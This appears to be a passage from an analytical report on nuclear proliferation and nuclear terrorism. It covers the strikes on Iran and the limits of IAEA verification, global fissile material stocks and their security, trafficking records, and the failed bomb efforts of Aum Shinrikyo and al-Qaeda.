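So Iran's lack of a bomb can't be a failure of capacity like Libya's. Iran came very close and stopped, probably because staying just short of a weapon gave it bargaining power at a lower risk of war. Outsiders can only infer this motive from its behaviour.

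### Sabotage

Foreign governments spent years trying to slow Iran's nuclear program without a war. The Stuxnet computer virus broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and another attack in 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old weapons program. Explosions damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020 and the plant's power supply in April 2021.

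Sabotage probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by months each time, and perhaps by years in total, but did not stop it, because a state can train new scientists and build new enrichment halls. Within a week of the April 2021 explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaching its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the inspectors never went. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three sites.

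The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was then operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the strikes put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action (*June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, Iran International, 2025). Iranian officials have said the damage ended enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The association thinks Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived.

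Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September, then cancelled them in November after the agency's board demanded a full account of its uranium. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited none of the sites hit in the strikes and all of the others except an unfinished power plant.

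American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, hitting some nuclear sites, and inspections stopped. In June the two governments reached an initial deal to end the war. The draft American officials read to journalists would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But American strikes were continuing in late July. US intelligence analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

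By November the large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no settlement. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" from the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

### What the IAEA can verify

The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month, so inspectors normally check such material monthly. By November 2026 they had not seen Iran's HEU for 17 months. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives the last figures the agency can defend, which are for the stock on 13 June 2025. They combine Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and estimates from plant records.

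| | Last established | Unknown since |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | How much survives, in what form, and where |
| All enriched uranium | 9,874.9 kg, most of it below 5 percent | How much survives, and where |
| Enrichment plants | Three operating plants, all hit in June 2025 | Whether any enrichment continues |
| The fourth plant, at Isfahan | Iran's declaration of 12 June 2025 | Its exact location, and whether it holds nuclear material |
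| Centrifuges | Inspectors lost access to the workshops in February 2021 | How many Iran has, and whether it is making more |

The gap in the last row is the oldest. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut off access to its centrifuge workshops more than four years before the strikes, so nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges it had stored away from the plants. The Institute for Science and International Security has pointed to a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible place to rebuild.

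The agency still has satellite images, and in February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images cannot show what the vehicles carried. The agency and Western governments believe most of the stock is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, but they have not measured it.

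The IAEA said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" about the fourth plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran says talks on inspections can't proceed while the United States threatens its nuclear sites (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its program.

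Bombing destroyed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, and outsiders lost most of their knowledge of its uranium stock. Iran lost its plants because it could not deter an attack, but it kept its territory, its engineers and probably its uranium, which both sides still treat as a subject for negotiation.

### What the statistical studies can show

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) compared countries year by year and found that those that had received "sensitive" nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that had not. Sensitive assistance means help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, or the supply of weapons material. It lets a state skip design stages, learn from people who have already solved the problems, spend less and attract less scrutiny.

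Montgomery, citing Kroenig, counts at least 14 of these transfers between 1958 and 2002. Twelve governments received them. Four of the twelve have nuclear weapons (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) and eight do not (Algeria, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Japan, Libya and Taiwan). Countries in general are far less likely than these recipients to have nuclear weapons. But the six other states that built weapons did so without such transfers, and North Korea is counted among the four successes even though its first bomb did not depend on Khan's centrifuges.

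Governments also do not receive help at random. France helped Israel partly because Israel already wanted a bomb badly enough to ask, and a country that determined might have succeeded anyway. Statistical controls for wealth and foreign threats remove some of this bias, but nobody has a good measure of determination. Only four recipients succeeded, so reclassifying one or two cases could change the estimated effect a good deal.

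According to Hymans, successful nuclear programs that started before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those that started later took about seventeen. At least half of the projects launched since 1970 have definitely failed. Programs slowed down even though the technology was becoming easier. Hymans attributes this to the states that were now trying, most of which had weaker institutions and more personal rule than the early nuclear powers.

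The later average covers only three successful programs, those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, so a single slow program raises it a lot. It also depends on the starting date chosen for each program, which is often a guess. Because it leaves out programs that never finished, it understates how long a typical attempt would take.

In *Frustration and Delay*, Lisa Koch (2019) attributes slow programs partly to supplier controls, which rarely make a bomb impossible but do make it harder to build. Engineers who are refused a purchase have to go back to a harder method, and the delay gives their government more time to change its mind or accept a bargain. Pakistan's twenty lost years on the plutonium route fit this account well, but South Korea fits it less well because American pressure mattered more there than the missing equipment.

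Hymans's and Koch's explanations both predict slower programs after 1970, because supplier controls tightened from the mid-1970s, just as states with weaker institutions were starting programs. The trend alone therefore cannot distinguish between them. Iraq's and Libya's programs were badly managed and faced supplier controls. Pakistan's program was also badly supervised and faced controls, but it succeeded with Chinese help.

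Larger comparisons offer some support for regime type as an explanation. Way and Weeks (2014) found in *Making It Personal* that dictators who rule personally, without a party or army able to restrain them, are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Montgomery notes that such regimes also seem to succeed less often, because they govern badly.

These studies cover only government programs, so they can compare better-run states with worse-run ones but cannot estimate how much a program loses without a state. That estimate would require several non-state groups that had made long, serious attempts to produce fissile material, and none exist.

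## How fissile material could pass from a state to a group

A group that cannot make fissile material has to get it from a state. Thieves could steal it, someone who works with it could sell it, or a government could hand it over. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, points out that each route requires a state to act or be negligent, and concludes that policy against nuclear terrorism should focus on governments.

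Weapon material may already have passed between states. China reportedly gave highly enriched uranium to Pakistan, and some is suspected to have been stolen from NUMEC for Israel. No non-state group is known to have received enough for a bomb.

### Who holds the stock

The world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). Most of the HEU is 90 to 93 percent U-235, so it amounts to roughly 45,000 significant quantities. The plutonium amounts to about 70,000 more.

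*Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues) estimates national holdings at the start of 2024 as follows, in tonnes.

| | HEU | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 193 |
| United States | 481 | 87.6 |
| France | 29 | 102 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 120 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 |
| India | 5.7 | 11 |
| Pakistan | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 |
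| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 |
| Japan | Counted below | 44.5 |
| States without nuclear weapons | About 4 | Almost all Japan's |

Russia and the United States hold about 94 percent of the world's HEU. Plutonium is more spread out because several countries extracted it from used power-reactor fuel to make new fuel. Weapon designers prefer other plutonium but could use this kind. The United Kingdom stores 140.9 tonnes of civilian plutonium, including 21.7 tonnes that belong to Japan, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Russia's civilian stock grew by 1.2 tonnes in a year, or 150 significant quantities.

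International safeguards cover less than 1 percent of the HEU. Safeguards and other monitoring together cover about 165 tonnes of the plutonium. For the rest, outsiders depend on each government's own guards and bookkeeping.

The estimates are also too rough to reveal a theft. Friess and colleagues put Russia's HEU for weapons at 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120, and that uncertainty alone amounts to more than 4,000 significant quantities. France may have about 25 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium or as little as 6, depending on how long its enrichment plant ran.

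### How much has gone since 2006

Estimates from the mid-2000s put the combined stock of HEU and separated plutonium at more than 2,300 tonnes. The Carnegie Endowment reported 1,900 tonnes of HEU at the end of 2003, and IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2006* put separated plutonium at about 500 tonnes. Carnegie's headline total was higher, at over 3,700 tonnes, but that must include plutonium still inside used fuel.

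The stock is now about 1,810 tonnes. All of the decline is in HEU, while the plutonium stock has grown by about 70 tonnes. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from old warheads and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. By mid-2006 it had diluted 275 tonnes, enough for about 11,000 bombs, and it finished in 2013. The United States was also diluting its own surplus HEU.

IPFM's own 2006 estimate of HEU was roughly 1,700 tonnes, rather than 1,900. About 325 tonnes of that awaited dilution in the two countries. By the start of 2024 only about 18 tonnes remained to be diluted, all of it American. So about 300 tonnes had been diluted and can no longer be used in weapons, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the fall from 1,700 to 1,240 tonnes. Naval reactors probably used up another 50 tonnes.

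The remaining hundred tonnes or so disappeared from the figures only because estimates and counting methods changed. IPFM has lowered its estimate for Russia by about 90 tonnes more than Russia diluted. The newer tables also leave out uranium that has been in a reactor, so they count only 3.7 of the 5.4 tonnes of civilian HEU that France declares. However, they make the American stock look larger, because they give its actual weight, whereas the 2006 figures converted all HEU to its equivalent at 93 percent enrichment. RECNA, a nuclear research centre at Nagasaki University, warned readers of its 2024 tables that an apparent rise in HEU came from a change in how it treated one uncertain estimate.

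### Guarding the material against theft

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its fissile material sat at sites that had depended on closed cities and a powerful security service for protection. *Securing the Bomb 2006*, a Harvard study by Bunn and Wier (2006), describes the worst conditions that followed, including large holes in fences and some buildings with no detector at the door to catch an employee walking out with plutonium.

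The United States paid for better security at former Soviet nuclear sites, partly through a program called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. It bought fences, alarms and systems to account for nuclear material, and gave grants to weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. By the end of the 2005 budget year, comprehensive security upgrades were complete at 54 percent of the former Soviet buildings that held vulnerable material, and the two governments aimed to finish upgrading an agreed list of sites by the end of 2008.

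New equipment solved only part of the security problem. Bunn and Wier report that some guards patrolled without ammunition and that staff switched off detectors or propped open security doors. They doubted that even the improved buildings could stop half a dozen employees working together or 30 to 40 trained attackers, about the number who seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, in 2004. In 2001 the general in charge of guarding Russia's warheads confirmed that terrorist teams had twice scouted storage sites whose locations were secret, according to *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016).

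Research reactors, which both superpowers had supplied abroad, were a separate problem because many ran on HEU. In 2004 American auditors cited a count of 128 research reactors and associated sites with at least 20 kilograms of HEU each. Some had little more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. University laboratories cannot afford military guards, so the United States launched a program that year to convert such reactors to low-enriched fuel and remove the HEU.

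Removing fissile material is more dependable than guarding it, because removal leaves nothing to steal. At four Nuclear Security Summits of about 50 leaders between 2010 and 2016, President Obama pressed other governments to give up their material. According to Litwak, the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015. Removals continued in 2026, when the United States took 13.5 kilograms of HEU from a research reactor in Venezuela (ThreatCluster, 2026).

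### What has lapsed

The Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016, and Russia did not attend the last one. By then Russia had also ended its work with the United States under the Nunn-Lugar program. American experts no longer visit Russian sites to check their security, though the sites may be well guarded.

The plan to dispose of surplus plutonium has also collapsed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each, or about 4,250 significant quantities. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and left it in October 2025. The United States stopped its own disposal program in May 2025 and offered the surplus to industry, IPFM reports. If companies take it, weapon-usable plutonium will be in more places.

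Less is also known now about some states' fissile material. China stopped declaring its civilian plutonium after 2016, and Britain's 501 kilograms of civilian HEU left European safeguards when the country left the European Union. The IAEA has not seen Iran's HEU since June 2025. Russia still makes HEU and was the only country producing it for export in 2017, according to *Russia's use and stockpiles of highly enriched uranium pose significant nuclear risks* (2017).

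### The trafficking record

An employee who can carry material past the guards is harder to stop than a raiding party, and small thefts by insiders could add up. In 1998 employees of a Russian nuclear facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of HEU. If enriched to 90 percent, that would have been two-thirds of a significant quantity.

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is the best record of material that leaves official control. Member states reported 4,626 incidents to it between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 (8 percent) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68 percent probably were not, and the IAEA could not tell for the other 24 percent.

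Only about 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material of any kind, including natural uranium. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources for hospitals or industry, which thieves often take for resale or scrap value. These sources could contaminate an area but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Going by the shares in BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024), about 86 percent of the roughly 359 serious cases were attempts to make money, fewer than 2 percent involved malicious use, and the rest were scams.

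HEU and plutonium appear in very few cases. The latest published breakdown, in Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, lists 12 incidents with enriched uranium and 2 with plutonium from 1993 to 2019. Earlier totals were higher, at 18 cases to 2004 and 16 to 2014. A running total can fall only if someone reclassifies old cases, and Bunn and Wier describe the IAEA dropping one plutonium case, apparently because the amount was so small.

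Most seizures of HEU or plutonium involved grams. The largest were in 1994, when police seized nearly 3 kilograms of HEU in St Petersburg and 2.7 kilograms in Prague. No seizure since has reached a kilogram, and none on record included enough material for a nuclear explosion.

The small seizures may still matter, because smugglers sometimes offered the material as a sample of a larger stock. In Moldova in 2011, smugglers claimed to have nine kilograms of HEU, about a third of a significant quantity, and access to plutonium. They had a real buyer, from Sudan. Bunn and colleagues write that the uranium closely resembled material seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001, which suggests that someone has held a stolen stock since the 1990s. Moldovan police believe the ringleader, a retired Russian colonel, is still free. Sellers in this trade often lie about what they have, so the nine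 kilograms may never have existed, but the resemblance between the three seizures is physical evidence that doesn't depend on the sellers' honesty.

### What the record leaves out

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database contains only what governments choose to report. In 2025, just 34 of its 145 member states reported anything, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The number of incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributes to late reports of older incidents. Whether an incident is classed as trafficking also depends on what the government says about it, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page.

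A larger gap is that police mostly catch amateurs. The IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded. A thief who altered the accounts, sold to one trusted buyer and never tried again would leave no trace in the database. The theft would show up only if the plant kept good enough records, and NUMEC did not.

Insiders have stolen weapons-usable material, in kilogram amounts at least twice, and some of it may still be missing. There is no sign that anyone has assembled enough for a bomb on behalf of a group. The absence of a nuclear attack in the three decades since the Soviet collapse also suggests that no group has obtained that much, though it does not rule out a sale to buyers who did not know how to use the material.

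### Lieber and Press on deliberate gifts

The fear that a hostile government would secretly give terrorists a nuclear bomb helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that this fear is unfounded. A government that did not mind retaliation could use the weapon itself, so giving it to a group makes sense only if the government expects to remain anonymous. Lieber and Press think it would be identified.

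"Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists" examines how often attackers are identified, using more than 18,000 attacks over a decade from the Global Terrorism Database. The attackers were known in about 40 percent of attacks that killed four people or fewer and in 73 percent of those that killed more than 100. They were known in 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. The paper's explanation is that governments put more effort into solving deadlier attacks.

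Lieber and Press must then show that identifying the group would identify the government behind it. Few governments sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government would also be trusting the group with its own survival, so it would probably pick one that foreign intelligence services already associated with that government.

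The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* argues that the fear of a handover did not justify attacking Iran. It also urges American officials to stop complaining in public about weaknesses in nuclear forensics, the tracing of material by its isotopes, because such complaints encourage enemies to think they could get away with an attack. Investigators usually solve attacks with intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies.

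Many specialists agree that a government is unlikely to give fissile material to a group deliberately. Bunn and Wier judged in 2006 that a handover was a smaller danger than theft, because governments want to survive. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that a government would give up control of its most valuable weapon when it could arm the same group with conventional ones.

### Do ordinary attacks predict a nuclear one?

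These figures are less reliable than they appear. The 73 percent is based on few cases because attacks that kill more than 100 people are rare. Terrorists also often claim their attacks because they want the credit, whereas people carrying out a secretly sponsored nuclear attack would have strong reasons to hide their role. And a database entry that names a group does not show that anyone could have proved which government helped it, or how long the investigation took.

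Other differences make a nuclear attack easier to trace. A group can get ordinary explosives almost anywhere, but fissile material from only a few places. Leah raises the problem of extrapolating from ordinary attacks, but finds Lieber and Press convincing on this point.

Deterrence doesn't require certainty that the state would be blamed. Even if the chance of blame were 73 percent, a leader who gave away a bomb would be risking the regime on roughly one-in-four odds. The argument would hold even if the data were far off, provided the leader cares about survival and is the one who makes the decision.

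More states would be suspected of supplying a group's fissile material now than in 2013. Iran, which the United States calls the leading state sponsor of terrorism, has since produced more than ten significant quantities of HEU, and the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors in 2017. With three suspects instead of one, investigators would have to rely more on what they knew about the group to identify the supplier.

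### Insiders, collapse and negligence

The argument covers only deliberate transfers by governments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts the statistics but objects that they address an unlikely scenario, and that a group is much more likely to steal material and build a device itself.

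Leah notes that Lieber and Press assume the material would come from a state, not from an individual such as Khan. Other governments could not prove how much Pakistan's army knew about his sales, and Pakistan was never punished for them. An official considering a sale might expect any retaliation to fall on his country rather than on him. Threats against governments affect him only if they lead his superiors to watch him more closely.

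When a government is collapsing, there may be no one left to supervise the people who guard its fissile material. The Soviet Union is the only nuclear-armed state to have collapsed so far, and kilograms of HEU leaked even though Russia kept control of the Soviet warheads. Litwak worries most about Pakistan, where extremists have tried to infiltrate the nuclear establishment, and North Korea, which an American defence secretary said would "sell anything they have to anybody who has the cash to buy it". A North Korean regime that expected to fall would have less to fear from retaliation, and its officers might have material to sell.

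Negligence is the hardest case for deterrence. Since 2006 the United States has said it would hold "fully accountable" any state that helped terrorists get nuclear weapons, but it has not made clear whether that includes a state that merely guarded its material badly. The threat of punishment might make such a government spend more on guards, but Litwak points out that it also makes the government less willing to cooperate with the United States on security. A government that expected punishment would also have a reason to hide a theft in the first days, when other countries would have the best chance of finding the material.

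## The groups that sought a bomb, and what their failure shows

Whoever steals fissile material needs a buyer, and very few terrorist groups have tried to buy any. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Brian Jenkins (1977) found no evidence that any group had yet tried to acquire nuclear material. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) suggests there may have been no group with both the ambition and any chance of success until the late 1980s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda were taking shape. Bunn and Roth (2017) count at least these two groups as having made significant efforts since then. The Islamic State had more land and money than either, but no known bomb program.

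### Aum Shinrikyo, 1992 to 1995

Shoko Asahara, the founder of Aum Shinrikyo, taught that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would bring on Armageddon and that only his followers would survive it. He turned towards violence after the cult did badly in Japan's 1990 general election.

RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) is the fullest public account of Aum's nuclear work. The cult recruited more than 300 scientists, many of them graduate students, by promising laboratories and unlimited research money. Their degrees were in medicine, biochemistry, biology and genetic engineering. None was clearly a nuclear physicist, and many were not leaders in their own fields.

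Asahara looked first to Russia, where the cult may have had as many as 35,000 followers. In 1992 he led a delegation to Moscow that met the vice president and the speaker of parliament. Oleg Lobov, who headed Russia's Security Council, gave the cult a building in Moscow and reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million. According to American congressional investigators, Aum also recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. But the nuclear energy minister refused to meet the cult's representatives.

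Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member of Aum, visited Russia eight times in 1994. His notebook contained the words "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a price of $15 million. American investigators could not tell whether the note recorded a real negotiation or only a wish. Nobody in Russia is known to have sold the cult any nuclear material. The RAND researchers suggest that Russian officials may have suspected Aum of working for a foreign intelligence service, or that they took its money for smaller favours but would not supply nuclear weapons.

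In 1993 the cult bought Banjawarn, a remote sheep farm in Australia, to test chemical weapons and mine uranium. Two front companies held the mineral licences, and 25 members flew there with mining equipment in their luggage. They found little uranium, and Australia later refused to let key members back in. Aum was probably pursuing the Russian and Australian routes at the same time. RAND presents Australia as the fallback after Russia, but Hayakawa made his eight trips to Russia the year after the cult bought the farm. Even if the farm had yielded enough ore, Aum had no plant to enrich it.

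On 20 March 1995 Aum members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, and police in Japan and Russia then broke up the organisation. Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would begin that year, which left Aum too little time to wait for a nuclear program. His chemists were also much further along than anyone working on a bomb. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, the political scientist John Mueller quotes an estimate that Aum spent $30 million on sarin production alone. That is more than Kemp's estimate for a small centrifuge plant, so Aum could have afforded to begin a nuclear program.

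### Al-Qaeda, 1993 to 2001

Al-Qaeda began looking for nuclear material while Osama bin Laden lived in Sudan. In late 1993 his aide Mamdouh Mahmud Salim agreed to a scheme to buy enriched uranium, but the sellers offered low-grade reactor fuel that was useless for a weapon. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, told a New York court in 2001 that the group had been willing to pay $1.5 million for uranium in Khartoum, but he did not know whether the sale had gone through. Swindlers also sold the group "red mercury", a supposed weapon material that does not exist.

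Mueller doubts the Khartoum story. Al-Fadl had reasons to embellish, since he had left al-Qaeda after stealing $110,000 from it and had tried to sell his account to several governments. The man who supposedly bought the uranium told the journalist Lawrence Wright that the episode never happened, and so did a Sudanese intelligence agent. But both men had reasons to deny it.

The Taliban government sheltered bin Laden after he moved to Afghanistan in 1996. In 2001 he met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had spent 38 years in Pakistan's nuclear program. Bin Laden told him that an allied Uzbek group had supplied some radioactive material, and Mahmood reportedly answered that it could not be used in a nuclear weapon. Mahmood had worked in the civilian program and probably did not know how to build a weapon himself. RAND's researchers think bin Laden may have wanted him mainly to recruit other scientists.

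After the American invasion that autumn, soldiers and journalists found nuclear documents in Kabul. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security examined them and concluded that the designs would not have worked. American specialists found no fissile material and no sign that the group had ever had any.

How hard al-Qaeda tried to build a bomb is still disputed. Bunn and Roth describe a focused effort that reported directly to Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, and got as far as crude tests with conventional explosives in the Afghan desert. Mueller cites sources who say that bin Laden had little interest and refused to pay for the work. A budget found on an al-Qaeda computer listed only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on unconventional weapons, apparently all for chemical and possibly biological work. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September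 2001, reportedly said that the nuclear effort never went beyond searching the internet.

One computer might not show everything the group spent, and a prisoner had good reason to play down the program. Still, on either account al-Qaeda, like Aum, ended up without usable material. It had been safe in Afghanistan for five years, about as long as Kemp's figures imply a group would need to develop, build and run a small centrifuge plant. The Taliban could keep foreign police away, but they governed one of the world's poorest countries and had no nuclear industry that could help al-Qaeda.

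Al-Qaeda lost this refuge in the invasion. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2009), Evan Montgomery (not the Montgomery who studied Khan's network) judged that the group had become much less capable of a nuclear attack, but warned that its leaders were recovering in Pakistan's border areas. No nuclear attempt by the group has become public since then.

### Why buyers kept failing

An illicit buyer has to find a seller without running into the police, and then has to judge what the seller is offering, which al-Qaeda's agents were poorly equipped to do because they were not physicists. RAND concluded that swindlers, undercover officers and ignorant middlemen made it hard for a real buyer to meet a real seller.

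A case from the Congo shows what such a buyer might have got. In the 1970s two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa. In 1998 an Italian smuggling ring offered one of them for sale, at first claiming to have nuclear missiles. The buyers, who were undercover Italian police, haggled the price down from 40 billion lire to 22 billion, about $12.6 million. The rod contained about 280 grams of uranium enriched to roughly 20 percent, or 56 grams of U-235, which is about one five-hundredth of a significant quantity.

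All the weapons-usable material in confirmed seizures would not have been enough for a bomb. Moore's review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* counts 18 seizures that governments had confirmed to the IAEA by the end of 2004. They totaled 8.5 kilograms of HEU and 0.37 kilograms of plutonium, less than a third of a significant quantity of HEU and less than a twentieth of one of plutonium. The total would miss undetected sales, but Moore quotes the Canadian analyst Robin Frost's reply that failing to detect a large market cannot prove that one exists. Frost is right, but that failure can't prove that there is no such market either.

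Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site to steal material, which he calls something of a puzzle given how poorly some research reactors were guarded. Terrorists had not instigated any of the confirmed thefts by insiders either. The closest case came out in a 2003 Russian trial, which revealed that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. Bunn thought the client might have been linked to terrorists, but nobody has shown a link.

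### The Islamic State

The Islamic State took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014 and lost it in July 2017. It taxed millions of people, sold oil and recruited engineers and doctors from abroad. The US National Academies (2024), in *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks*, wrote that the group attempted to fulfil most of the functions of a state.

It also captured some nuclear material. In July 2014 Iraq told the United Nations that the group had seized nearly 40 kilograms of uranium compounds from Mosul University. The IAEA said the material was low-grade and posed no significant proliferation risk. If it was natural uranium, it was less than 1 percent of the amount needed to produce one significant quantity of HEU. The group also gained access to a store of cobalt-60, a radioactive material that hospitals use to treat cancer, but is not known to have used it.

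The most worrying sign came from Belgium, where police discovered that people connected to the Islamic State had secretly watched a senior nuclear industry official. He had access to sites holding enough HEU for several bombs. Nobody knows what they wanted from him, and Bunn and Roth concluded in 2017 that there were "only hints" of nuclear interest from the group.

The Islamic State's record shows that a group can have land, money and engineers and still not start a bomb program. It doesn't show how such a program would have gone, though the group's three years in Mosul would have been too short for even a small centrifuge plant.

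A theft would have taken far less time, and the group had real advantages there, with cells in Europe and money for bribes. As far as is known, it never attempted one, which looks more like a choice than a defeat.

### Could a group with material finish a weapon?

No non-state group has ever had enough fissile material for a bomb, so nobody has seen a group try to build one. Specialists who consider getting the material the hardest step disagree about how hard it would then be to build the bomb.

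Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, argue that a capable, well-organised group with enough material "might well be able to make at least a crude nuclear bomb". They say that government studies have repeatedly reached this conclusion. They think sceptics make two mistakes. The first is to cite Iraq, which spent billions and still failed. Iraq spent the money on producing material, a stage that a group with stolen material would skip. The second is to compare a terrorist device with a military weapon, which has to be safe, reliable and small enough for a missile. A group might accept a device that was none of these.

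Bunn and Wier also call such an attack one of the hardest a terrorist group could attempt, and say that neither Aum nor al-Qaeda seemed to have assembled the necessary skills. Evan Montgomery similarly called a crude device difficult but "within the realm of possibility".

Mueller relies on people who have worked with weapons or nuclear materials. Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, thinks it "far-fetched at best" that an isolated group with poor tools and unreliable electricity could build a bomb. Two physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Five Los Alamos scientists were less absolute in an earlier paper that Mueller also cites. They thought a group could overcome the problems if it prepared adequately for them, but that failing to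 foresee a single hazard could end the project.

Much of *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) concerns the people a bomb plot would involve rather than the physics. The plotters would have to corrupt insiders, any of whom might inform on them or cheat them. They would need to gather skilled specialists without alarming the specialists' families, employers or neighbours, and then keep everyone loyal for months or longer. If staff at the plant had noticed the theft, police and intelligence services around the world would be looking for the plotters the whole time. Mueller points out that Aum ran a large secret research facility, so this is possible, but no one was searching for stolen uranium then.

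The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bunn and Wier ask whether a competent team could do the work if left alone, while Mueller asks whether a real group would be both competent and left alone. A group could be competent and still be disrupted. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the narrower technical disagreement between Younger and the government studies, because much of the evidence is secret and should stay secret.

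### The Nth Country Experiment

The American government once tested part of the question. By early 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons and China was close to joining them. Officials wanted to know how many more could follow, up to an "nth country", according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). The laboratory at Livermore, California, hired young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb using only public information.

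The project ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names the participants as D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden. Two began the work and the third joined later. They had computer support from the laboratory but no access to its secrets.

The laboratory judged that the participants had produced a credible design. They learned that a device built to their plan would have had about the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to press interviews summarised in the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). The government has released only part of the final report, with heavy deletions. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds it striking that an official study had found, decades earlier, that essentially no secrets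 remained in designing such weapons.

The official conclusion was that a state with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, and the experiment was well designed to test that. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, because the physicists received salaries for three years, worked openly in one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world and had nothing to fear from the police. They also never built anything, and Mueller's experts say the difficulty lies in going from a general design to a working object.

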